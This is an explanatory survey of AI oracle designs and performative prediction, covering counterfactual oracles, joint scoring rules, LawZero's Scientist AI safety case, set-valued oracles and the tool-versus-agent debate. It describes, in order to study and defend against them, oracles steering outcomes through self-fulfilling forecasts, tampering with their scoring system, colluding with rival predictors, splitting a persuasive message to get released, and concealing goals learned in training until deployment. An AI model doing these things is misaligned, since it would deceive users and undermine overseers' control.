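The reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *o* is the answer, *F* is the true value, *S* is the scoring rule, and *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. The score counts only when the answer stays hidden, and in that case *F* doesn't depend on *o*. The assumption behind proper scoring rules therefore holds again, and the best answer is the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer.

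In the bank example, suppose the chance of a run is 20 per cent when the newspaper prints no forecast. When the paper printed every forecast, announcing that a run was certain earned the highest score, 0.892. If only unprinted forecasts are scored, the same announcement earns −0.6 on average, while an honest forecast of 20 per cent earns 0.68.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 invented companies with profits from 0 to 25. A small neural network predicted the profits and learned only from cases where its prediction was hidden from investors. When investors saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if investors saw a prediction of 6. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because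 publication raised profits to 30 per cent above the prediction.

People may need a forecast that their own response will make wrong. Suppose a flood will cause $10 million of damage if a city does nothing, and a forecast of *x* million leads to preparations that reduce the damage to 10 − 0.8*x* million. The counterfactual oracle forecasts $10 million, the city prepares, and the damage is $2 million. An oracle scored on its published forecasts would score best by forecasting about $5.56 million, the fixed point where the forecast equals the resulting damage. The damage would then be about $3.56 million higher than after the $10 million forecast.

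Hiding answers, however, means that one time in a hundred the city gets no warning and suffers the full $10 million of damage, which adds an average of $80,000 per forecast. Officials might refuse to hide a warning at all if lives were at stake. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a variant that hides the answer only in the model of the world that the system uses to choose its answer. Nobody has to go without a warning, but the quality of the answer then depends on how accurately that model predicts what happens when nobody reads it.

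The design also restricts what users can ask. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is hidden. Otherwise, the automatic system has no result to score the answer against.

### The wrong world for a reader

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that when an outcome depends on what the user believes, the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world". The answer assumes that the user never learns it, which is false once the user has read it. An insurer deciding how much to set aside for flood claims needs to know the damage after the public warning, which is $2 million. The oracle's figure of $10 million, the damage expected without the warning, would lead the insurer to set aside far too much.

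Holtman points out that people who ask about risks want predictions they can use to stop the predicted outcome. The city needs to know what will happen if it does nothing, so the oracle should predict the world in which no one reads its answer. Heitzig's objection therefore applies to the insurer's question but not to the city's. Heitzig proposes that oracles answer questions like the insurer's directly, with a set of values instead of a single number.

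Random hiding can still help the insurer a little, because chance alone decides which forecasts people see. Over many forecasts, the operators could estimate the average effect of publication by comparing outcomes after hidden and published forecasts. If they hid 1 per cent, they would need thousands of forecasts to collect a few dozen hidden cases.

### From hidden cases to live ones

A capable model trained only on hidden cases might still give self-fulfilling answers once people read them. Training on historical data raises the same worry.

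The best reply comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who discussed a closely related scheme in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Wei Dai (2019) quotes the central argument in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The training cases are drawn at random after the system has answered, so if the system can't predict the draw, it can't tell them from the cases in use. A model that gives self-fulfilling answers to live questions will therefore also give them in the training cases, where the answers are hidden and score badly, and training will correct it. Historical data don't offer the same protection, because a model may be able to tell an old question from a live one.

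This guarantee concerns average behaviour. An answer that does serious harm the first time someone reads it has a 99 per cent chance of reaching a reader instead of the scoring system. Training can make such answers rare, but it can't take one back after someone has read it.

The guarantee also depends on the scoring system. Discussing Dai's post, Alex Turner, another safety researcher, objected that the score comes from a physical machine, which a capable enough oracle might tamper with. Dai replied that a program that only compares a stored answer with an independently recorded outcome is much harder to attack than a human judge. But Dai conceded that a model trying to predict accurately and a model trying to get a good score by any means would behave identically until tampering became possible. A hostile group might also take over the scoring system before the outcome is known and reward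 answers that had helped it. For reasons like these, Dai considers it wrong or misleading to call the design safe without qualification.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question after the draw has hidden the first one's answer. The first oracle could anticipate this, and its best answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's forecast.

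Separate owners could cause the same trouble by accident. Suppose two newspapers run identical oracles and each hides 1 per cent of its forecasts at random. When one paper hides its forecast, the other still publishes 99 per cent of the time. If the published forecast gives a 90 per cent chance of a bank run, publishing it makes that the true chance, and the hidden forecast scores well by matching it. The scoring then rewards self-fulfilling forecasts again, although each paper has followed the rules. A commenter on Dai's post noted that owners could avoid this by sharing one random draw, so that all their oracles' forecasts were hidden at the same time. That might work for two newspapers, but it would be difficult for competing companies that don't know about each other's systems.

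### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which may choose only from a list of answers that its operators consider safe. The simplest list is "yes" and "no". For a longer list, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only answers shorter than that. People always read the answer, so the oracle can help with questions whose outcome depends on people acting on the answer. For example, a funder could support the research project the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

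Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers limits the harm an answer can do, but the oracle can still be rewarded for steering the outcome. If a newspaper asks whether there will be a run on the bank, "yes" is on the list and may cause the run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. The worst questions are those where predicting an unlikely outcome is enough to make it likely.

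Each reward must also depend on only one answer. If an oracle's reward depended on a series of answers, it could gain by giving answers that were harmless individually but formed a dangerous message together. Splitting a question between oracles can create the same risk. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to five bits, which allow 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for five bits each. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half of the answer before asking for the rest. If they can only check the two halves together, each oracle could supply half of a ten-bit message that persuades someone to release them both.

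### A separate forecast for each action

Another approach, from Zezulka and Genin, is to forecast what would happen under each available decision. The counterfactual oracle gives only one of these forecasts, the one for when people ignore it. Having all of them would help both the insurer and the city.

Hudson illustrates the advantage, and a new problem, with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. Patients of a certain type have a 90 per cent risk without this care and a 20 per cent risk with it. If the unit asks for a single forecast, the best-scoring one is exactly 70 per cent. A higher forecast would trigger the extra care and so turn out badly wrong. A forecast of 70 per cent doesn't trigger it, so nine in ten of these patients die.

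Honest forecasts for both options would show that the extra care saves lives. But the unit can check only the forecast for the option it chooses. Deaths are easier to predict at a rate of 90 per cent than at 20 per cent, with an expected squared error of 0.09 rather than 0.16. A predictor therefore gets a better expected score by falsely forecasting that the extra care would raise the risk above 90 per cent. The unit then withholds the care and never finds out that the forecast was false.

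In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem is general. If a user always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule for a single predictor can guarantee both honest forecasts and the best choice, unless the rule itself favours some outcomes over others. In their example, which Hudson repeats, the user chooses between two actions. Suppose the user is a farmer who can plant wheat, which has a 50 per cent chance of making a profit, or barley, which has a 25 per cent chance. The predictor earns the logarithmic score, calculated with natural logarithms.

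| Forecast for wheat | Forecast for barley | Crop planted | True chance of profit | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 25% (honest) | Wheat | 50% | log 0.5 = −0.693 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (honest) | Barley | 25% | 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 = −0.562 |

The lie about wheat raises the predictor's score by 0.131 and halves the farmer's chance of a profit. The forecast for barley is accurate, so the predictor will look reliable in the farmer's records.

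The farmer could prevent this by sometimes planting the crop that looks worse. Hudson cites a 2011 result by Chen and colleagues, who divide the score by the probability that the user would take the action. If the farmer plants the worse-looking crop 1 per cent of the time, its score is multiplied by 100, so on average both forecasts carry equal weight and lying about either lowers the predictor's expected score. But this requires the user to take every action occasionally, however disastrous it looks. Rewarding the predictor according to how well things turn out for the user would avoid that, but the user would have to specify in advance what counts as a good outcome.

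### Scoring two predictors against each other

Hudson instead uses two predictors and gives each its own score minus the other's. The farmer takes the more optimistic forecast for each crop and plants the crop that then looks best. If both predictors know the true chances, their expected scores are:

| Forecasts | Crop planted | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | Wheat | 0 | 0 |
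| A gives wheat 20%, B is honest | Wheat | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| Both give wheat 20% | Barley | 0 | 0 |
| A gives barley 60%, B is honest | Barley | −0.253 | +0.253 |

Barley is still easier to predict than wheat, but planting it raises both predictors' scores by the same amount, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the gain. Neither predictor can change the other's forecast, so once the farmer has chosen a crop, each can improve its result only by being more accurate about that crop.

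The proof relies on the fact that an honest predictor can never expect less than zero, because no forecast has a higher expected score than the true one. The two predictors' results always add up to zero, so both expect zero in any equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its forecasts alone. If both understate wheat, either one can gain 0.223 by switching to the honest forecast, which the farmer will believe because it is more optimistic. If both overstate barley, one can gain by reporting the truth about it while the other's forecast still leads the farmer to plant it. Neither lie can be part of an equilibrium, so the farmer plants wheat and both forecasts for wheat are honest.

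Forecasts for barley then go untested, so nothing directly rewards the predictors for making them accurate. But if both were badly wrong about barley, one could make it look slightly better than wheat, get the farmer to plant it, and still outscore the other. This limits the size of the errors. Hudson also proved that only scores that sum to zero in this way can reward honesty without favouring particular outcomes, so this incentive is unlikely to arise by accident.

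The list of actions must be detailed, since a forecast about "planting wheat" could still influence which field the farmer uses. If the list is very long, the farmer can split it in half, ask for a forecast about choosing from each half, and repeat with the better half. Narrowing a thousand options to one this way takes about ten comparisons.

All this assumes that the predictors have the same information. Suppose that predictor B has no information and gives every crop a 50 per cent chance. B's expected score is −0.693 whichever crop the farmer plants, so subtracting that constant no longer cancels A's gain from barley. Suppose also that the farmer averages the two forecasts, which Hudson proved works for two equally informed predictors. By giving wheat 20 per cent, A lowers wheat's average to 35 per cent, below barley's 37.5 per cent. The farmer plants barley, and A gains the same 0.131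 as when it had no rival.

Using two copies of one model would give both predictors the same knowledge. But as Hudson notes in *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a forum account of the same research, each copy must then treat the other's forecast as outside its control. A copy that expected the other to match any change it made would expect a score of zero whatever it predicted, so it would have no reason to be accurate. Hudson calls ensuring that models reason in the required way an open problem. Hudson also spent much of the project looking, without success, for a rule that works when predictors have private information.

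Collusion is less of a problem if the predictors care only about their scores, because they cannot both gain by colluding. When both give wheat 20 per cent, each scores zero, as if both had been honest. But if they shared some other goal that barley would serve, lying together would not lower their scores, and the only deterrent would be the chance to gain 0.223 by abandoning the lie. The scoring rule also assumes that predictors can do nothing except predict. A predictor that could act in the world would gain by making its rival wrong, for example by predicting that the favourite will lose an election and then bribing the favourite to withdraw.

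### Training with and without a rival

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated user with randomly generated preferences was more likely to take actions that looked good according to the forecasts. Hudson deliberately made the training calculation include the forecast's effect on the user's choice, an effect that ordinary supervised learning leaves out.

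When Hudson scored the model on its own, it became very accurate about the actions the user took. Its accuracy over all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, at which point the user's results stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself, because the worse the model's forecast for an action was, the more it gained by discouraging that action and the less it gained by correcting the forecast. When Hudson scored the model against a copy of itself, both measures of accuracy and the user's results kept improving.

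In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the user. Scoring a model against an identical copy reduced the manipulation about as well as removing the forecast's influence from the training calculation. Hudson then randomly switched off parts of the network so that the two copies made slightly different forecasts, which reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the influence. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate copy gains if the user takes the action the copies disagree about.

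The simulation confirms that the incentive works when a model is trained directly on it. It is weaker evidence about models that plan ahead or have their own goals, and Hudson expects experiments on current models to reveal little about such models.

A second predictor also helps when a newspaper wants to publish a single forecast instead of one for every action. Hudson's version publishes the first predictor's forecast and lets the second respond privately before the outcome is known. In the bank example, if the first predictor exaggerated the chance of a run, the second would beat it by giving the true chance, so the first can avoid losing only by announcing a fixed point. But both predictors score zero at all three fixed points, so the competition doesn't favour the forecast that would save the bank.

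## Scientist AI and the choice among self-fulfilling answers

Hudson's scoring does not determine which of several correct forecasts a newspaper should publish. Scientist AI, a design from the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, moves this choice from the part of the system that learns into ordinary code that people can inspect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) first proposed the design, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave a formal argument for its safety.

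Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded LawZero, explains the motive in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). Developers first train today's models to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, then reward the models for completing tasks and pleasing human raters. Either stage can produce goals that nobody specified. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues propose a highly intelligent system with few means of acting and no goals of its own.

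### From source text to released answer

The process starts by converting source texts into records that are true however unreliable their authors were. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The training data record only that the company said so on a certain date. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. The only records they enter as plain facts are direct measurements, the output of programs that someone has run, and proofs. They list requirements for this conversion but do not provide an algorithm.

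Developers then train a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate how likely any statement is to be true. For each recorded claim, the training must include a hidden variable for whether the claim is true. Suppose that 70 per cent of similar products are safe, and that companies claim that 95 per cent of the safe ones and 80 per cent of the unsafe ones are safe. A company's claim then raises the chance that its product is safe only from 70 to about 73 per cent. A language model trained to continue the company's text, by contrast, would learn to repeat the claim.

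The Predictor is a network that approximates the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating initial beliefs, called the prior, on every record in a fixed dataset. It approximates the posterior because nobody can calculate it exactly for so many statements. The prior favours explanations with short descriptions. A second network, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements that might help, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each. In this design, an answer is "honest", even if it is wrong, when it depends on the data, the prior and the model but not on the effects of giving it.

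The outer code, called the Scaffold, controls which answers are released. It queries the Predictor for the probability of a harm specified by the designers, both if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If releasing the answer would raise that probability too much, the Scaffold returns "no prediction" instead.

In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55 per cent chance of working and estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the Scaffold withholds the figure. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 per cent, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. The threshold applies to this multiple, so an increase from 1 in a million to 42 in a million would count almost as much, which makes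 the check sensitive to rare disasters.

The comparison assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which would be false for the city waiting for a flood warning. Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis.

### Consequence-invariant training

In consequence-invariant training, the effects of deploying a prediction never influence which model is selected. Bengio and colleagues apply this rule to the training objective, the method of updating the network and the choice between checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). None of these may reward or penalise a Predictor for what its answers cause, or for what anyone expects or wants them to cause.

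Developers may therefore keep the checkpoint that best fits the fixed data, but not the one that makes the smallest errors after release. Choosing by errors after release would reward a model for steering events to match its predictions. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. The rule also forbids training on users' ratings, because the model's answers affect those ratings.

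The Predictor can still be trained to forecast consequences. It can be asked, for example, how likely a bank run is if the newspaper prints 90 per cent, provided that training rewards it only for the accuracy of its answer and not for the run happening or not happening.

Developers may also record what happens after a release and add it to the dataset for a later training run. Repeating this resembles the retraining that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analysed, and may converge on a stable model. But the rule covers only the developers' training process, so it can't prevent the selection by customers that Hudson described.

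Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically, using symmetry. They swap two futures that the prior treats as equally likely, such as heads and tails on a fair coin, throughout the description of the future. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats every Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike, so it can't favour a Predictor for giving answers that lead to heads.

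They illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right each turn. The published forecast can set the chance of a step to the right anywhere between a quarter and three-quarters. A Predictor that respects the symmetry between left and right can't steer the marker to +5 from both sides, because any push it gives at one position must be mirrored at the opposite position. But it can steer the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image. How much the condition rules out depends on the symmetries of the event, which the paper does not analyse for realistic cases. The condition would also be hard to verify from a trained system's answers alone.

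### A bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor

Training could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, even if it never rewards one. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, with the Scaffold's checks in place, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, compared with releasing no answers at all. Their main theorem limits the chance of getting one at any point in training:

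chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R* and *C*, they sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by loss, which here measures distance from the posterior. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. *C* is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. The numbers in this example are invented:

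| Distance from the posterior | Dangerous per million before training | Multiplied by training | Dangerous per million after training | Chance that training ends in this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2 | × 3 | 6 | 5% |
| Medium | 5 | × 8 | 40 | 15% |
| Small | 1 | × 20 | 20 | 80% |

Here *R* is 5 per million and *C* is 20, so the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most 100 per million, or 1 in 10,000. The actual chance is about 22 per million, which is the average of the fourth column weighted by the fifth. It is below the limit because the largest share and the largest multiplier are in different bands. The proof uses the same average. No band's share after training can exceed *C* × *R*, so the average can't either.

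The bound is useful only if *C* is far smaller than 1/*R*. If training could multiply the share by 100,000 in this example, the theorem would guarantee only that the chance was at most half.

The case for a small *R* is that serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. In one of the paper's examples, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. Suppose harming each user takes 100 replies that the Predictor wrongly passes as safe. If 1 per cent of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

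Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors could easily share a cause. For example, a Predictor that had learned the false rule that agreeing with a distressed user is harmless might make all 10,000. If 1 per cent of Predictors had learned that rule, *R* would be at least 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the rarity can disappear if the harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalises.

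The argument for a small *C* is that consequence-invariant training provides no signal towards dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them if they happened to share a feature that it rewards. One proposed test is to compare Predictors with similar losses and check whether anything visible to the training process, such as gradient size, predicts which are dangerous.

Researchers could disprove a claimed value of *R* by finding many dangerous Predictors in a narrow band, but failing to find them would not confirm the value. Random networks almost never predict well, so sampling them would reveal little about the low-loss bands where successful training ends.

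### Which parts are proved

Bengio and colleagues use "theorem" and "proposition" only for results that follow deductively from their definitions and requirements. They prove that the bound holds for any training process with a finite *C* and that the exact posterior satisfies the symmetry condition. They argue, rather than prove, that *C* and *R* are small. They expect *C* to be small because of consequence-invariance, which the proof of the bound does not use.

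They also argue, without proof, that the Predictor will learn to explain claims by facts about the world instead of imitating the people who made them. One fact can explain what many people say in different places, so explaining claims by facts gives a shorter description of the data. They assume that with enough computation the Predictor will approach the posterior on the questions people ask.

Another condition is that a perfect Predictor would itself be safe to use. The Scaffold checks each answer separately, but small risks can accumulate. If each of 500 answers raised the odds of harm by 1 per cent and the effects multiplied, the odds would rise about 145-fold. Designers would have to rule out such a build-up for each system.

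The theorem also measures harm by the posterior's estimates instead of the true probabilities, so it misses dangers that the data don't reveal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

### Choosing between correct forecasts

The counterfactual oracle deals with performativity by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Scientist AI can predict what happens after people read the answer. It treats the released answer as an intervention, a value that someone sets from outside, rather than as evidence about the past. If the Predictor treated a printed forecast of 90 per cent as evidence, it might infer that the bank's accounts were already in a bad state, since that would explain the forecast. Treating the forecast as an intervention prevents this inference,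 because an intervention can change only what happens after it.

In the bank example, the Predictor can therefore estimate the chance of a run for every figure the newspaper might print. The Scaffold then searches for figures that would come true if printed, and finds 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Because this search runs in the outer code, people can see how the system chooses among the three figures.

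If no figure would come true, the Scaffold can choose the figure with the smallest gap between forecast and result, such as 50 per cent in the earlier threshold example.

When several forecasts would come true, the Scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people have audited. Bengio and colleagues allow criteria that measure fit to the fixed data, the size of the gap, and the predicted probability of harm. The bank's three forecasts all come from the same Predictor and have no gap, so fit and gap size can't separate them, and the choice depends on how harm is defined.

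If the designers define a bank run as the harm, the newspaper prints 10 per cent. The chance of a run is 20 per cent if it prints nothing, so this forecast lowers the odds, while a forecast of 90 per cent would multiply them by 36. But a regulator might believe that the bank is insolvent and that keeping it open will cost depositors more. If the designers adopted the regulator's view of harm, the same Predictor and code could print 90 per cent. Both forecasts are honest, and in both cases the system still steers the outcome, but it does so through a written rule that people can read and dispute.

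The theorem applies to whatever event the designers name, so it doesn't require a perfect definition of harm. But Bengio and colleagues concede that writing a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

### Reporting a set of values

Heitzig wants to keep the oracle from choosing between correct forecasts, because he worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any freedom in that choice. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of a single number, and that a mathematical rule fixed in advance determine the set.

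He illustrates the problem with a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard people work and how much they invest. If the oracle announced 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the chance of success would equal the number announced. However, 0.8 is unstable, because small departures from it grow with each new forecast. If the oracle declines to answer, the chance of success is 0.4.

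Requiring only that the outcome fall within the announced set does not determine which answer to give. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} can both meet this requirement, and they do not overlap, so there is no single smallest set to serve as the default. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always meets it too, but gives the founder no information.

Heitzig sets a stricter test. A reader might narrow the set down and act on only part of it, so the oracle must consider the reaction to every part, including the empty set, which stands for no answer. If *f*(*C*′) is the chance of success when people act on the part *C*′, the announced set *C* must satisfy:

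*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ is any part of *C* }

Readers can narrow down such a set to any probability in it, but not to one outside it.

The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists. It applies because adding values to a set can only add to the possible reactions. Unlike the theorem behind the 1954 papers, it doesn't require the response to be continuous. If the answer has no effect on the outcome, the smallest set contains only the ordinary probability.

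### Working out the startup's answer

The example needs a rule for how people react to a single value and to a range. Heitzig uses this curve for a single value *p*:

*g*(*p*) = *p* − (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.8)(*p* − 0.9)(25*p*/12 + 25/36)

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so those forecasts come true. For a set whose lowest and highest values are a distance *w* apart, with midpoint *m*, the chance of success is:

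(1 − 0.6*w*) × *g*(*m*) + 0.6*w* × 0.4

The wider the range, the more it unsettles people and pulls the outcome back towards the 0.4 they would reach without an answer.

To find the smallest set, start with the empty set, work out the reaction to each of its parts, collect the results, and repeat:

1. The only part of the empty set is the empty set itself, and the reaction to it is 0.40.
2. Announcing 0.40 leads to 0.31, so the set becomes {0.40, 0.31}.
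3. Announcing 0.31 leads to 0.23, and announcing both values leads to 0.27. The set becomes {0.40, 0.31, 0.27, 0.23}.

The single-value reactions continue through 0.17 and 0.14 towards 0.10. The smallest set contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, along with scattered points up to 0.40. It doesn't include 0.8 or 0.9, because the process starts at 0.4, below the unstable value of 0.8, and every reaction moves it further down. If the process had started at 0.85, it would have climbed towards 0.9 and missed 0.1.

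The even-handed variant starts from the no-answer value of 0.4 and all three self-fulfilling values. It then finds the smallest set that contains them and passes the strict test. That set is the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90.

Heitzig also considers allowing only unbroken intervals, which are easier to report and to calculate. In the startup example, filling the gaps in the smallest set gives the interval from 0.10 to 0.40. Under mild conditions on how people react, the interval always runs from the no-answer value to the fixed point that repeated forecasts would reach if they started at that value.

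### The price of refusing to choose

Telling the founder that her chance of success is between 0.10 and 0.90 treats every self-fulfilling value equally, but it gives her little to plan with. By the example's formula, her chance after hearing this range is about 41 per cent, almost the same as with no answer. If the oracle had announced 0.9, her chance would have been 90 per cent, and the forecast would have been correct.

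The smallest set gives her a worse chance of success. It runs from 0.10 to 0.40, so its midpoint is 0.25 and its width is 0.30. The formula then gives 22 per cent, little more than half her chance if the oracle had given no answer. The rule prevents the system from favouring an outcome, but it can't make the answer harmless. If the designers had named the startup's failure as the harm, the Scaffold would have chosen 0.9.

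The rule also requires designers to choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one, and to decide whether to allow sets with gaps. Someone must decide what the founder and her investors see when the oracle gives no answer. This choice affects the starting value, and so determines which self-fulfilling values the smallest set can reach. The advantage is that designers make these decisions once, before anyone asks a question.

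The calculation depends on knowing how people would react to answers they never receive. Each question shows only how people react to the set that was announced, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate their reactions to the others. The amount of computation can also grow quickly, since a set of four values has 16 subsets and a set of 16 values has 65,536. Restricting answers to intervals can avoid this growth, because the oracle then only has to follow a single sequence of numbers.

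Heitzig suggests his rule as a way for the Scaffold to settle ties without human judgement. The Scaffold currently releases one number, so it would have to be adapted to release sets. He also suggests using sets in the safety check. If the estimated probability of harm were a range, the Scaffold could release an answer, withhold it or refer it to a person, depending on the upper end of the range.

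### Hidden goals and missing experiments

Neither the Scaffold's criteria nor Heitzig's rule would help much if the Predictor supplied false estimates. As Rubi and Johannes described, a network might acquire a goal by accident during training and conceal it by answering correctly until the system was in use.

Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would have to appear either in the Explainer's written statements, where auditors could read it, or in a pattern of false safety estimates, which the training objective penalises and which they expect to be rare. They require a minimum share of the training to go to questions about harm, though no finite training run can cover all of them. They also concede that the network might hold beliefs that it can't express in words, and reading its explanations would not reveal those beliefs.

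A LessWrong commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raised a different possibility, that something equivalent to a persistent goal could arise without any hidden aim wherever the system's picture of the world is mistaken. The theorem covers this case in principle, because it defines danger by a Predictor's effects. Whether such Predictors are rare again depends on the unproved size of *R*.

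*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the earlier version of the proposal, argues that a system that only observes can't learn what causes what. When two things occur together, either may cause the other, or something else may cause both, and finding out which often requires an experiment. In the comments, another reader replied that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly, which gives a model some evidence about causes. In the 2026 paper, the dataset is also expected to include the results of past experiments. But the paper assumes, without proof, that the data will be informative enough, and any new experiment would have to come from the Scaffold or from people.

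The same post objects that if someone asked how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an AI agent to do it. The Scaffold could withhold that plan if the designers had specified a harm that covered it and the Predictor detected the risk.

### What the safety case leaves out

The theorem covers only dangers that arise within a single Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse by people, questions designed to trick the system, and agents built on top of the Predictor. They also exclude harm from uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, so a disaster caused by one mistaken assurance that something is safe would not contradict the theorem.

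The Scientist AI proposal assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to make the posterior itself steer events. It treats this as difficult to do and very unlikely to happen by accident. If someone did it, even a perfectly honest Predictor would serve that person's purpose.

The theorem also does not cover systems with several interacting Predictors. Predictors that are safe separately might not be safe together, as with the two newspapers' counterfactual oracles.

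LawZero has not yet reported a trained Predictor. Its research page lists overviews of the design and an experiment in which existing language models detected artificial disturbances to their own internal activity. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale. Bengio and colleagues suggest an intermediate experiment: further training an existing language model with their method to see whether it reasons more accurately and safely. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first be used to check the actions of other companies' AI systems and block actions it judges too risky.

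## Why answer-only systems are turned into agents

The agents that LawZero hopes to check are now mainstream products. In 2012, Karnofsky predicted that developers would normally build tools instead of agents. His prediction started a long argument about why anyone would turn a working tool into an agent.

### The 2012 exchange

Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how advanced AI would work. His evidence was that most ordinary software already worked that way. Even Watson, the IBM system that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, could simply list its best answers with a score for each.

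Some people had told him that rivals would race to build agents to gain power. He replied that the extreme danger of letting a computer act before its builders were very sure of it was already conventional wisdom. Anyone who ignored that warning would also ignore the Singularity Institute's theories about safe goals, he argued, so the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

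Yet Karnofsky's own proposal included a way for a tool to become an agent. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he suggests that a tool could gradually get more freedom to collect data as its developers learned which steps no longer needed human review. A system administrator who commented on the full critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, said he did much the same at work. He would write a program to answer a question, and once its answers proved reliable, he would let it act with as little human input as possible.

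Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied that "tool" was an English label and didn't tell anyone how to build a safe planner. No planner can examine every possible plan, so the plan it displays depends on its search method as well as on the goal. Its explanation may also be too long for a person to read, just as a chess program's reason for a move may be a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users may have no way to confirm by reading that the protein will work. They could make the protein and test it, but they would then be carrying out part of the plan.

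If designers tried to solve this by rewarding explanations that leave the user with accurate expectations, a planner could score well by recommending a plan whose result is easy to predict, as in the bank example.

Yudkowsky concluded that a planner's output needs nearly as much care as an agent's action. In a comment on the critique, he wrote that an advanced "tool" going wrong would look much like an "agent" going wrong, though he didn't completely deny that tools were safer. His argument is strong for plans that nobody can evaluate but weak for Google Maps, where a driver soon notices a bad route and loses only a few minutes.

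He also disputed Karnofsky's description of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory, cars apply stability control and trading programs place orders without human approval. People overestimate how much software only makes suggestions because suggestions are the part they see.

### The cost of waiting for a person

The essayist Gwern developed the case for agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up a larger share of the total time. If a human reviewer accounts for half of a trading program's delay, no improvement to the program can make trading more than twice as fast.

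Suppose an AI system takes 60 minutes to write a change to a company's software and an engineer takes 10 minutes to check it. Skipping the check would save a seventh of the total time. If a later system writes the change in 6 minutes, skipping the same 10-minute check would save more than 60 per cent of the total, so the company is more tempted to do without the engineer.

The arithmetic is certain, but whether it favours agents is an empirical question that depends on how much is lost through delay and how much damage the reviewer prevents. A trading firm may lose its profit in a fraction of a second, whereas a company developing a drug over several years can spend a week reading a proposal.

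Gwern also argues that reviewers eventually stop being useful, and his best evidence is chess played by people with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, the human partner's mistakes, including mouse slips, were increasingly deciding games. But chess players learn within hours whether they were right to overrule the program, while a manager who overrules a business plan may never find out.

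### Learning by choosing

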